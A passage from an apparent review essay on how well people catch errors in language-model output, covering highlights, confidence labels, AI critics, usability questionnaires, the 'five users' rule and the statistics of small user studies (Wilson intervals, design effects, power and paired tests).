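However, better highlights do not always help professionals much. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied translators who corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The translations came from a specialised system, not an instruction-tuned model. Of the 42 professionals involved, 24 did the main editing, six in each of four conditions. One group had no highlights, two had automatic highlights, and the last had near-ideal highlights, which marked the words that at least two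 of three other professionals had changed.

No type of highlight made the translators consistently faster, and the near-ideal highlights had only a modest advantage over automatic ones. The effect on speed depended on the text. Compared with their own later work without highlights, two thirds of the translators who had highlights were up to twice as slow on biomedical abstracts, but two thirds were up to three times as fast on social media posts. The experiment had six people in each condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

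Unlike highlights, which mark parts of an answer, a label stating the model's confidence applies to the whole answer. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people answers with various confidence labels, with sources or with neither. The labels and sources slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured impressions, so it does not show whether people caught more errors. Eight users interviewed by the researchers had conflicting ideas of what "confidence" meant. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so she would not need to check it herself.

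*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that ranks the doubtful parts of a long answer, explains what the doubt is about and offers ways to respond. In a small study, 18 participants used both this tool and plain confidence cues to check answers with a limited budget for verification. With the tool, they verified more efficiently, directed their effort better and reported a lower workload than with the cues.

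### AI critics

A critic is a model that points out faults in another model's output. At OpenAI, McAleese and colleagues trained a critic for code, CriticGPT, and compared it with contractors working alone and contractors who had its help. The contractors with help started from CriticGPT's draft review and could delete, edit or add comments.

These teams caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones. Their reviews were also more complete than those of contractors working alone. The contractors often deleted the critic's comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added their own, so they contributed more by filtering out false complaints than by finding further bugs. The researchers tested the teams only on code with known bugs, so the experiment does not show how often a critic would lead people to reject correct code.

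More recent critics may cause this problem. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of hardware code, which describes a chip's circuits, and found that they rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs. The AI citation checker described earlier had a similar weakness.

False complaints are a bigger problem when errors are rare, because they can outnumber the true ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a critic flags 95 of them but also flags 30% of the 900 right ones. The checker then has 365 flagged outputs to investigate, of which only 26% are wrong. A checker who investigates them all properly would still catch most errors while leaving 635 outputs unread. One who trusts the critic would reject 270 right outputs, and one who tires of false complaints may start dismissing the true ones. *RTLReviewBench* advises teams to treat a reviewer's explanations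 as claims that need checking, especially if the reviewer rejects a lot.

A critic's list may also steer people towards the points it raises. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 based on the same AI-written critique, whereas the original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but a shared critique could make people's errors more alike, which would make a majority vote less reliable.

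### Cheaper checking or added persuasion

One possible explanation for these results is that an aid helps when it makes checking easier than redoing the task, and hurts when it makes answers more persuasive. Lim and colleagues cite earlier work which similarly suggests that explanations help only if people can verify the answer, and that people verify only if the effort is low enough. The explanation becomes circular if any harmful aid can be called persuasive after the fact, but its two parts make separate predictions that can be tested. Easier checking should save time without reducing sensitivity, or raise sensitivity in the same amount of time. Persuasion should make people accept more answers, both right and wrong.

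The experiment by Irons and colleagues fits both predictions. Passages saved time while leaving sensitivity almost the same, and one-sided explanations led participants to accept more answers, both right and wrong. But the explanation was also the quickest aid to use, so the idea needs refining. An aid has to make it easier to compare the answer with evidence, not just to reach a verdict.

A fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues summarise, comes closest to a direct test. People relied on the model more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict than when they saw the verdict. In experiments described earlier, search results also helped readers tell false answers from accurate ones, while longer explanations only made answers more convincing.

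Other results fit less well. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, participants found fewer errors and raised more false alarms with the plan format than with the step-by-step format. Persuasion should have reduced false alarms, so a drop in sensitivity is more likely, perhaps because the plan gave readers more text to connect with the steps. The near-ideal highlights also fit poorly, since they showed translators where to look but did not make them consistently faster. Locating a suspicious phrase may be a small part of the work if the translator has to read the whole sentence anyway.

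An aid can also help people without improving their checking, because the model knows more than they do. Both aids in the study by Shi and colleagues raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when the law or medicine calls for treating groups differently. People without help often got these questions wrong when the model got them right, so following its advice helped. But following the model also makes people miss errors in tasks where they would have judged better alone. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for the person's own verdict before showing the model's. Earlier research on AI-assisted decisions supports this approach, but they did not test it.

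## Small user studies: what usability and usefulness scores measure

Researchers who build a new tool for working with a language model often test it on a small group of people and publish the questionnaire scores. These scores measure how participants felt about the tool, not how many wrong outputs they accepted, so a tool can score well even when its users miss most errors.

### A typical study

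A small user study usually has five to 30 participants. Each spends about an hour working through a few tasks with the tool, often on a video call with the researcher. Some researchers ask participants to think aloud, saying what they expect and what puzzles them as they go. Others give each participant two versions of the tool in varying order and compare the ratings. At the end, participants fill in questionnaires and answer open questions in an interview.

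Small samples are normal in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use software. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a finding by Caine that the median user study at conferences such as CHI, the field's main conference, had 20 participants, and that three quarters had no more than 46. *CollaClassroom* (Sayeed, Saiem and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 560 CHI papers in which the most common sample size was 12.

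The model often writes its answers live, in response to whatever participants type, so two participants may never see the same output, and nobody has prepared reference answers for it.

### What participants rate

The System Usability Scale (SUS) is a ten-item questionnaire that yields a score from 0 to 100. Participants mark their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) prints the full form, in which favourable and unfavourable statements alternate. To score it, a researcher subtracts 1 from each answer to an odd-numbered statement and subtracts each answer to an even-numbered statement from 5. Every statement then contributes between 0 and 4 points, and multiplying the total by 2.5 gives the score. An invented participant might fill in the form like this:

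| Statement, shortened | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. Needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. Easy to use | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Would need technical support | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
| 6. Too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it fast | 5 | 4 |
| 8. Very awkward | 1 | 4 |
| 9. Felt very confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10. Had a lot to learn first | 2 | 3 |
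| Total | | 34 |

The SUS score is 34 × 2.5, or 85. Suppose this participant approved five drafted emails without noticing that two were wrong. The form has no item that would record the missed errors. A second participant who caught both errors might feel less confident (2 instead of 4 on statement 9) and find the tool more inconsistent (4 instead of 2 on statement 6). Each change takes two points off the 34, so the second participant's score would be 30 × 2.5, or 75, which is lower than the score from the participant who missed the errors.

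Other questionnaires measure perceived usefulness, which is how helpful participants say a tool is. The Usefulness, Satisfaction and Ease of Use (USE) questionnaire has short statements such as "I am satisfied with it". The technology-acceptance scales, which Fred Davis published in 1989 to explain why people adopt some software and not others, cover perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use. A typical statement is that the system would make the participant's work easier. Participants who agree after an hour with a tool are predicting how it would affect their work.

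People's forecasts of how much time an AI system will save them may partly reflect their general attitude to AI. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for literature reviews, participants estimated the time it would save, although none of them had completed a full review with it. They could choose under 25%, 25–50% or over 50%, but not "none" or a loss of time. Those who expected larger savings also tended to trust unverified output more (rank correlation 0.30, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). High usefulness ratings may therefore come disproportionately from people who would check the system's output less.

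NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures workload by asking participants to rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance. Researchers average the six ratings, sometimes giving more weight to those that mattered most for the task. The performance rating records how successful participants believe they were, so errors they don't notice don't lower it. A low effort rating may mean that the tool made checking easier or that the participant did little checking. Most of the physicians who sent faulty AI-drafted replies to patients also said the drafts were safe and reduced their workload.

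A trust rating can consist of a single question or a few statements. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons and colleagues, 2026), which compared articles, passages and explanations, used three statements: that participants could trust the AI tool, were confident in it and found it reliable. Trust was highest in the group that caught the fewest errors. The four-item scale in *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* includes a statement that users can count on the system to be correct all the time. A participant who strongly agrees gives the tool the highest score on that item, even though no current language model is always correct.

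Trust ratings don't reliably track behaviour either. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that breaks a model's answers about research papers into claims and shows the evidence for each. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their measured reliance on the model and their confidence did not change significantly. One possible explanation given in the paper is that people distrusted the model more but trusted the transparent interface around it.

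A questionnaire cannot count hallucinations, even if it asks about them. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) modelled ten statements on the SUS and had 193 participants rate 386 sessions with language models. On a scale from −1 to 1, participants rated the models' factual accuracy at 0.34 and their openness about weak or uncertain content at 0.09. Participants answered related items consistently, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 (unlike Krippendorff's alpha, this measures consistency across related items), but their answers could still be mistaken. Müller and colleagues established no reference answers and stress that the scale measures perceived reliability, which nobody has yet compared with actual errors.

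*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies in which people made decisions with AI advice, separates subjective ratings such as trust from objective measures of behaviour such as over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). For someone checking a model's output, these correspond roughly to missed errors and false alarms. Measuring either one requires reference answers.

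### Where "five users are enough" comes from

Researchers often defend a small sample with the rule that five users are enough. It goes back to 1993, when Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer modelled how many interface problems a usability test uncovers as it adds participants. Let p be the probability that one participant reveals a given problem, for instance by failing to find a button. One participant fails to reveal it with probability 1 − p, and n independent participants all fail to with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected share of problems that at least one of them reveals is

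1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

*Developing a system for securely time-stamping and visualizing the changes* (2018), about a tool that tracks edits to online news, cites Landauer's value of 0.31 for p. Since 0.69⁵ is 0.156, five participants should reveal about 84% of the problems. With harder-to-find problems, the same five reveal far fewer:

| Participants | Problems found if p = 0.31 | Problems found if p = 0.05 |
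|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 23% |
| 7 | 93% | 30% |
| 12 | 99% | 46% |
| 26 | over 99% | 74% |

At p = 0.05, a study needs 37 participants to find 85% of the problems.

The value of 0.31 is also an average, and using an average makes the formula overestimate the share of problems that participants find. If half of a tool's problems have a p of 0.57 and the other half a p of 0.05, the average is still 0.31. Five participants would find nearly all of the first half but only 23% of the second, or 61% in total.

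In later tests, the rule often failed. *Usability testing* (2010), a review of the method, contrasts the early claim that four or five participants uncover 80–85% of problems with Spool and Schroeder's test of four websites, in which the first five participants uncovered 35%. By the formula, that corresponds to a p of about 0.08. The result also depends on which five people take part. According to *Developing a FPGA-supported touchscreen writing / drawing system for educational environments* (2017), Faulkner found in 2003 that different groups of five revealed from 55% to 100% of the problems known from the whole sample. The touchscreen's developers therefore tested it on ten people.

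Whatever the value of p, the formula gives the chance of discovering that a problem exists. Seeing one person fail to find a button may be enough for a designer to move it, but it is not enough to estimate a miss rate. Interface problems are also usually easy to see, because participants hesitate, click on the wrong thing or complain. Someone who accepts a wrong answer does none of this and seems satisfied. If errors are rare, the sessions may also contain hardly any. When 5% of outputs are wrong, seven people who judge three outputs each will see about one wrong output in total.

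### Four tools and their tests

Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026), in *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, used the rule for its original purpose. They tested a chatbot that recommends laptops on seven people, the number Nielsen and Landauer considered best for a small project. In remote sessions of about 40 minutes, participants thought aloud through three shopping tasks and rated the ease of each task and their satisfaction with the chatbot. They also answered parts of a chatbot usability questionnaire, giving an average rating of 4.36 out of 5. Six of the seven said they would use or try such a chatbot.

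The researchers learned more from the recordings than from the scores. Schott and colleagues identified seven usability problems, and the most serious was the explanation of the ranking, which was meant to help users understand and question the recommendations. It showed the penalties the ranking program had calculated for each laptop. One participant could not work out what a price penalty of 34% referred to, and another felt it was backwards that a higher number meant a worse match. Some penalties were for requirements that the chatbot had inferred but the user had never stated. Three participants opened the comparison window when they wanted the explanation.

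Schott and colleagues present these findings as design insights, not estimates of frequency. They also note that they did not measure task success or behavioural trust. The study gives good reasons to redesign the explanation, but it cannot show whether participants would have noticed a bad recommendation.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) tested a planning tool on 12 people. GPT-4 writes a plan, such as a week's schedule, and further language-model steps turn the user's request into formal rules. The tool translates these rules back into plain language for the user to confirm, and the user sets how strict each rule is with a slider. A model checker (a conventional program that tests every state of the plan against the rules) then lists the rules the plan breaks.

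Each participant worked on two planning problems with four versions of the tool: the full version, one without sliders, one without the rule translator, and GPT-4 alone. After each of the eight rounds, they filled in USE ratings and rated the quality of the output. The whole session, including interviews, had to fit into an hour and a half. Participants rated the full version as significantly more useful than each of the others. They also rated it significantly higher for quality and satisfaction than GPT-4 alone and the version without the rule translator. Differences in ease of use were not significant.

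Lee and colleagues conclude that the tool improved perceived quality, usability and satisfaction, and their data support this. They also write that such verification makes language models more reliable for planning. This is plausible because a model checker does find broken rules, but user ratings do not test reliability. Users confirm a plain-language version of each rule, so they could miss a mistake in the formal version. The model checker would then approve a faulty plan, and the user might rate it highly. To find such cases, the researchers would have had to compare the plans participants liked with what those participants had asked for.

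Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, recorded the behaviour and opinions of 26 creative professionals who developed story ideas about climate change with a model that quoted from research documents. In one of two 20-minute tasks, the tool underlined quotes in green, yellow or red depending on how well they matched the source, and clicking a quote opened the source at the right place. Average trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale. Perceived usefulness and perceived ease of verifying did not change significantly.

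Participants moved the cursor over citations an average of 21.4 times each in the version with colours, compared with 3.5 times in the version without. Xu and colleagues interpret this sixfold rise as greater engagement in verification. But 525 of the 555 hovers in the version with colours were on the underlined quotes, and the other version had no interactive quotes to hover over. On the numbered citation badges, which both versions had, total hovers were lower with the colours, at 30 compared with about 90. Participants opened sources about 67 times with the colours and 46 times without them, a difference that could be due to chance. However, low-confidence quotes drew more hovers each than high-confidence ones, so the colours did seem to direct attention to doubtful material.

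Xu and colleagues nearly had the data to count the errors that participants missed. After the sessions, they reviewed all 84 quotes that the tool had given medium or low confidence and found that 79 were wrong, including 37 fabrications. Checking which of the wrong quotes participants had relied on in their story ideas would have given at least a rough miss rate. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure error detection and cannot say whether verification became more accurate.

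Trust rose in this study and fell in *PaperTrail*, and both papers treat the change as encouraging. Xu and colleagues interpret the rise as a possible step towards trusting the right output, while *PaperTrail* interprets the fall as greater caution. Either could be correct, but one can't tell whether a change in trust is an improvement without knowing how often the output deserved trust.

Sayeed and colleagues built CollaClassroom, a tool that gives students a private chat and a group chat with a language model. Twelve students at Bangladeshi institutions used it in small groups for 30 to 60 minutes and filled in surveys before and afterwards. Sayeed and colleagues justify the sample size by citing claims that five to ten participants uncover most usability issues and that ten find over 95% of them. But their findings are mainly percentages and correlations, which those claims do not cover.

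For example, ten of the 12 students (83%) called the system reliable. The question appeared next to one about speed, and Sayeed and colleagues interpret the answers as a sign of consistent technical performance, although half of the students had seen at least a few error messages. Someone who reads only the summary could easily think "83% reliable" describes the model's answers, which the study did not check. Sayeed and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.86 between students' ratings of whether the model supported equal participation and whether it contributed meaningfully, but students who liked the tool may simply have rated it highly on both questions.

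### What reviews of the field found

Researchers are aware of many of these limits. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (Pang, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 papers on language models from the CHI conferences of 2020 to 2024. Authors acknowledged limits to the validity of their research in 139 of them (91%), most often because of the participants or the setting. Small samples and a lack of diversity were typical concerns. The review counted only limits that authors acknowledged, so the figure does not show how many studies were flawed.

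About 61% of the papers presented a new tool or prototype, compared with 24.5% in an earlier count of CHI papers on all subjects. Pang and colleagues suggest that language models have made prototypes easier to build. Studies of these prototypes are hard to repeat. Of the 146 papers that involved prompting a model, 59 did not publish their prompts. Of all 153 papers, 130 used or studied OpenAI's GPT models, which the company can change or withdraw.

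In 26 papers, the authors said they lacked suitable standards or measures for evaluating some aspect of the model. In one case, participants spotted errors in the system, and the authors replied that evaluating the correctness of such systems was still an active area of research. That may be true of open-ended output, but researchers can still plant a few errors and check whether participants notice them.

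Reviewers now seem less willing to rely on user studies alone. In *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI*, Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo (2026) interviewed 18 researchers who had written papers about systems built on language models, a category that roughly doubled at CHI between 2024 and 2025. The interviewees said that reviewers are especially suspicious of these papers and increasingly expect a technical evaluation as well as a user study. Because the interviewees volunteered, they may have had worse experiences than most.

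A technical evaluation is a useful addition to a user study, but it measures how often the system is wrong, while the user study measures how people feel about the system. A paper can include both without measuring how often people accept wrong output.

### What researchers learn by watching a few people

Some researchers think that people who demand larger samples and more measurement misunderstand this kind of work. Felix Navarro and colleagues trace the dispute to 2007 and 2008, when Olsen, and then Greenberg and Buxton, objected that reviewers had come to expect usability studies and give too little weight to other methods and contributions. In 2009, Landay complained that reviewers wanted large numbers of participants as proof of scientific value. Crabtree has since argued that the field loses important insights into how people live with technology when qualitative research is judged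 by standards such as reproducibility and generalisability.

The interviews about VeriPlan support this view. Eight of the 12 participants used the list of rules to check that the model had interpreted their request correctly before they looked at its answer, and five found that the list helped them tidy up a disorganised request. In the version without the rule translator, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misinterpreted their request and they could not correct it. One said it was more efficient to plan without the tool, since every solution would need double-checking anyway.

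Participants also used the tool in ways that a questionnaire would not have revealed. The sliders were meant for setting priorities, but six participants raised the strictness of rules that the model kept breaking, hoping to make it follow them. Four did not understand what the percentages did. Lee and colleagues could use these observations to improve the sliders, but they could not have learned what to change from an average usefulness rating.

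Observing people can also reveal a gap between what they say and what they do. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants who said they fully verified a model's output still accepted its summaries uncritically. Similarly, students who compared formats for presenting a model's reasoning often preferred formats in which they found fewer errors.

Small expert studies can also reveal unexpected model failures. Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, had seven cancer specialists review 50 drafts that explained treatment recommendations to patients. For half of the drafts, the model also received an expert's text as an example of style. The example improved most of the automatic quality scores, but ten of these 25 drafts contained an error that could harm a patient, compared with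 five of the 25 written without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the specialists' notes show clearly how such an example can cause errors. In six drafts, the model had copied content from the example, in some cases recommending a drug that was not meant for that patient.

Pakull and colleagues also asked the specialists how much effort it would take to make each draft suitable for patients, and how likely they were to recommend it to a colleague. The effort ratings rose with the number and severity of the errors (rank correlation 0.55). This suggests that perceived effort is somewhat related to quality when people first search a text carefully for errors. But the same specialists marked the errors and rated the effort, so an error they overlooked could affect neither the error count nor the effort rating. Two specialists reviewed each draft, which makes it less likely that both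 missed the same error, but the study did not measure how many errors each one missed.

A small study can count missed errors if the researchers know where the errors are. Biro and colleagues did this with only 20 physicians by giving all of them the same faulty drafts. A usability study could do the same by including a few outputs with known errors among the live ones. Think-aloud recordings might then show whether participants who missed an error never read the faulty passage or read it and found it convincing.

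## What a handful of participants can establish statistically

A study that plants errors and counts how many people miss them yields a miss rate, even if only six or 20 people take part. A different group of the same size would have produced a somewhat different rate. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of true rates that are compatible with the result. At the usual 95% level, about 95 of 100 studies would produce a range that contains the true rate.

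### Intervals for small counts

The simplest formula for the interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share and n the number of people. It works badly in small samples. Five of six emergency physicians removed an invented procedure from a drafted note, and for that result the formula gives a range from 54% to 113%. If nobody in a study misses an error, the range has no width at all, as if a dozen people could prove that misses never happen.

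Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. One takes each possible true rate p, works out how much samples of n people would vary if p were correct, and keeps p if the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. In the study of AI-drafted messages by Biro and colleagues, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error. Take the middle value, 14, or 70%. If the true rate were 50%, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or 11.2 percentage points. The observed 70% is 1.8 standard errors away, so 50% stays in the interval. A true rate of 45% would put the result 2.2 standard errors away, so 45% drops out. Solving for the exact limits gives

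(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Result | Observed share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care physicians who missed an error, 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% |
| Emergency physicians who removed the fabrication, 5 of 6 | 83% | 44–97% |
| Paid testers who blocked a dangerous command, 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% | 12–16% |

The emergency physicians' result is compatible with anything from a catch rate below one half to near-perfect checking. The physicians answering messages may miss such an error anywhere from about half the time to more than four times in five. Only the large experiment by Anthropic estimates its rate precisely. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many people.

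The 48–85% interval accounts only for chance variation in who took part. All 20 primary care physicians worked in one region. If physicians elsewhere read drafts differently, the true rate for physicians in general could lie outside that interval.

A small study can record no misses even when the true miss rate is substantial. Suppose 12 people try a tool and all of them catch the planted error. If the true miss rate is q, the probability of this is (1 − q)¹², which is 28% for a miss rate of 10% and about 5% for a miss rate of 22%. The result is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 22%, the one-sided 95% limit. Wilson's method gives a slightly higher limit, 24%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end and uses an approximation.

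If none of n participants misses an error, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/n, which is 25% for 12 people and 3% for 100. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% at that confidence level would take 59 people with no misses. A usability test in which none of a dozen users approved a harmful action is therefore weak evidence that users in general won't approve one.

### Repeated judgements and few errors

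Researchers can collect more data by giving each participant several errors. Biro and colleagues got 80 verdicts on faulty drafts from 20 physicians. These verdicts are not independent, because some people check more carefully than others. A careless reader's second miss adds little information about other people.

The intraclass correlation r measures how alike one person's results are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than the results of different people, and 1 when each person either misses all the errors or catches them all. With a miss rate of two thirds and r = 0.3, a person who has missed one error has a 77% chance of missing the next, compared with 47% for a person who has caught one.

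With m judgements per person, the uncertainty (as a variance) grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)r.

For four errors per person and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3, or 1.9. The 80 verdicts therefore carry about as much information as 80/1.9, or 42, independent ones. Treating all 80 as independent would give an interval of about 57–77% for the physicians' average miss rate, while the corrected interval is about 52–80%.

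The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, but the physicians' results fit it reasonably well. If their verdicts had been independent, the expected number of physicians correcting all four errors would have been about 0.2. With r = 0.3, a standard model of how ability varies between people gives an expected number of one or two. Biro and colleagues found one. That is far too little data to estimate r, but it is a reason not to assume that r is zero.

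Having each person judge more errors brings diminishing returns, and beyond a certain point only adding people makes the estimate more precise. If r is the correlation between judgments by the same person, 20 people can supply no more information than 20/r independent observations, or about 67 at r = 0.3, however many errors they judge.

The four errors are a sample, just as the physicians are. The aim is to learn how often physicians miss errors in drafts generally, and for that purpose the study has only four observations. If miss rates varied from one error to another with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over four randomly chosen errors would typically be off by about ten points, whether 20 or 20,000 physicians judged them.

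Four errors are too few to show that the kind of error hardly matters, even though all four had similar miss rates. If errors that most physicians catch made up 53% of all errors, a random draw of four would still include none of them one time in 20, by the same calculation as for zero misses. That calculation is optimistic because the researchers chose the errors deliberately rather than at random.

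A large number of participants can hide the same weakness. Anthropic does not report how many different dangerous commands the 1,053 testers saw. If there were only 10 or 20, the interval of 12–16% would apply only to those commands, and the rate for other commands could be well outside it. The emergency physicians' study is the extreme case because it included only one fabrication.

Showing fewer people more errors each is therefore sometimes the better use of a budget, even though it reduces the effective sample size. It also lets a researcher include several errors of each kind, such as wrong doses, omissions and outdated advice, and compare the miss rates.

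### How many people a comparison needs

Comparing two interfaces takes more people than estimating one rate, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose people miss 50% of errors with an old interface and 30% with a new one. A researcher assigns a separate group to each and wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, which statisticians call 80% power. The number needed in each group is about

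(1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For miss rates of 0.3 and 0.5, this is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.25)/0.04, or about 90 people per group if each judges one error. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| Miss rates compared | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | about 350 |
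| 30% and 50% | about 90 |
| 30% and 60% | about 40 |
| 30% and 70% | just over 20 |

With 12 people per group, a real difference between 30% and 50% would come out as significant only about one time in six. The other five times, readers might conclude that the new interface does not help. Small studies that do report a significant improvement tend to exaggerate it. With 12 people per group, the observed gap has to be about 40 points to count as significant, which is twice the true gap.

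Showing each participant several errors reduces the number of participants needed, but the design effect limits the reduction. With four errors each and r = 0.3, 43 people per group are enough to tell 30% from 50%. With ten errors each, 34 per group are enough, and adding more errors cannot reduce the number below 27.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) has a design of about this size. The researchers randomly assigned 129 undergraduates to one of four formats for presenting solutions to school mathematics problems, then excluded four students whose completion times were unusually short or long, leaving about 31 per format. Each student reviewed ten solutions, some with planted errors. If half of the solutions were faulty and r was 0.3, each format would have about 70 effective observations of misses. This is fewer than the 90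 needed to tell 30% from 50% reliably, but enough to detect a larger gap.

### Testing the same people twice

Researchers need far fewer participants if everyone uses both interfaces (a within-subject design). The comparison between 30% and 50% needs about 180 people in two separate groups, but only about 90 if each person judges one error with each interface, because everyone supplies two results. If a person's two results correlate at 0.3, the number falls to about 63. Careful people are careful with both interfaces, so comparing each person with themselves removes some of the variation between people.

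In such a paired comparison, only the cases where the two results differ count. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* compares two versions of an AI system on the same 213 prescriptions, one of them supplied with information from the drugs' package inserts. Here the units are prescriptions and the mistakes are the AI's own, but the arithmetic is the same for people who each use two interfaces:

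| | Hallucination with inserts | None with inserts |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination without inserts | 9 | 33 |
| None without inserts | 1 | 170 |

The 179 prescriptions on which both versions did equally well or badly provide no evidence about which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 34 would be equally likely to favor either one, so about 17 would favor each. The McNemar test measures how far the actual split of 33 to 1 departs from this. Its result is (|33 − 1| − 1)²/34, or 28.3, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

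A paired study can reach significance at the 5% level with as few as six people. For example, six people might miss an error with the old interface and catch one with the new, while nobody does the reverse. If the interface made no difference, each result would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the probability of so lopsided a split in either direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%. With five people, the probability would be 6.3%, which is above the 5% threshold.

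Testing both interfaces on each participant requires fewer people, but it also requires two sets of errors, because people cannot judge an error afresh once they have found it. The researcher has to swap the sets between the interfaces in case one set is easier. Participants also do better in the second round because they have learned the task, and worse because they tire or get used to clicking. The share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked fell from about 17% to 5% over long sessions. If fatigue caused even half of that drop, whichever interface came second would look much worse than it is. The emergency physicians in Seoul always edited the drafts second, so some of the time they saved may have come from already knowing the cases.

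Having half of the participants start with each interface cancels out the effects of steady learning or fatigue, but not the effect of one interface on how people use the other. Someone who has just worked with highlighted errors may keep looking for the same kinds of error when the highlights are gone, which reduces the measured difference between the interfaces. Researchers can check for this by analysing only the first round, but they are then comparing two separate groups and need more participants.

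### A recount of the reasoning-format study

Lim and colleagues compared reasoning formats in a within-subject study of 50 people, and their percentages are less precise than they look. They reported false alarms on 7.7% of correct solutions in the step-by-step format and 20.8% in the subproblem format. They stress that the second rate is about 2.7 times the first.

The paper's appendix gives the counts behind these rates as two of 26 for step-by-step solutions and five of 24 for subproblem solutions. Each participant judged each of these formats once, and about half saw a correct version. The counts include participants who answered "I cannot determine", so some of the false alarms may be expressions of doubt. If one more person had flagged a step-by-step solution and one fewer had flagged a subproblem solution, the rates would have been 11.5% and 16.7%.

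There were two false alarms among the 26 step-by-step verdicts (7.7%) and five among the 24 subproblem verdicts (20.8%). Fisher's exact test is suited to such small counts. If the format made no difference, a split of the seven false alarms at least as unlikely as this one would occur 24% of the time (p = 0.24), so chance could easily explain the difference. The Wilson intervals for the two rates are 2–24% and 9–40%, and the difference could be anything from 7 points in favour of the subproblem format to 34 points against it. Detecting a true difference between 7.7% and 20.8% with 80% power would take about 107 verdicts per format.

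The p-value of 0.24 overstates the evidence for a difference, because it comes from comparing the lowest of six rates with the highest, and these would probably differ by chance even if the format had no effect. A chi-squared test across all six formats gives a p-value of about 0.7. These tests treat all verdicts as independent, even though the same participants judged several formats. Correcting for that would not make so weak a pattern convincing. The study therefore does not show that any format causes more false alarms than another.

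According to the same appendix, participants flagged between 92% and 96% of the faulty solutions in every format, including 23 of 24 in the plan format and 22 of 24 in the step-by-step format. So when participants failed to locate a planted error in the plan format, they had usually noticed that something was wrong but picked the wrong step. False alarms do not differ reliably between formats either, so there is no good evidence that the plan format made people worse at telling faulty solutions from correct ones.

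The study's design may partly explain the high catch rates. Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. After two or three versions, a participant would probably know the right answer and could spot a solution that differed from it. Lim and colleagues randomised the order, which should spread this advantage evenly over the formats, but the advantage still makes the catch rates a poor guide to how people check a solution they see once.

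The formats differ much more in how well participants located errors than in how often they raised false alarms. Among participants who named a faulty step, 21 of 22 picked the right one in the step-by-step format, compared with 12 of 21 in the plan format (p = 0.004) and 12 of 23 in the template format (p = 0.002). A cautious correction for the 15 possible pairs of six formats multiplies these p-values by 15, to about 0.06 and 0.03.

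Comparing the step-by-step format with the plan format is fairer than comparing it with the template format, because the step-by-step and plan formats had planted errors in the same six problems. The template format also had errors in three factual problems, and those errors may have been harder to locate.

About four people judged each faulty solution in the step-by-step and plan formats. If the error in one plan seemed to belong to the neighbouring step, all four may have picked the wrong step for the same reason, but Fisher's test treats those as four independent failures. Lim and colleagues note that the results may depend on the type and location of the errors. The evidence that readers locate errors more easily in a single sequence of steps is fairly good for these six problems and uncertain for others.

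### What a few participants can show

A single participant is enough to show that a failure can happen. The journalist who kept a meaningless phrase because the AI had written it is an example. This claim doesn't need a confidence interval because it isn't about how often the failure happens. If a developer has assumed that nobody would approve a certain harmful action, seeing one person approve it is enough to show that the assumption is wrong.

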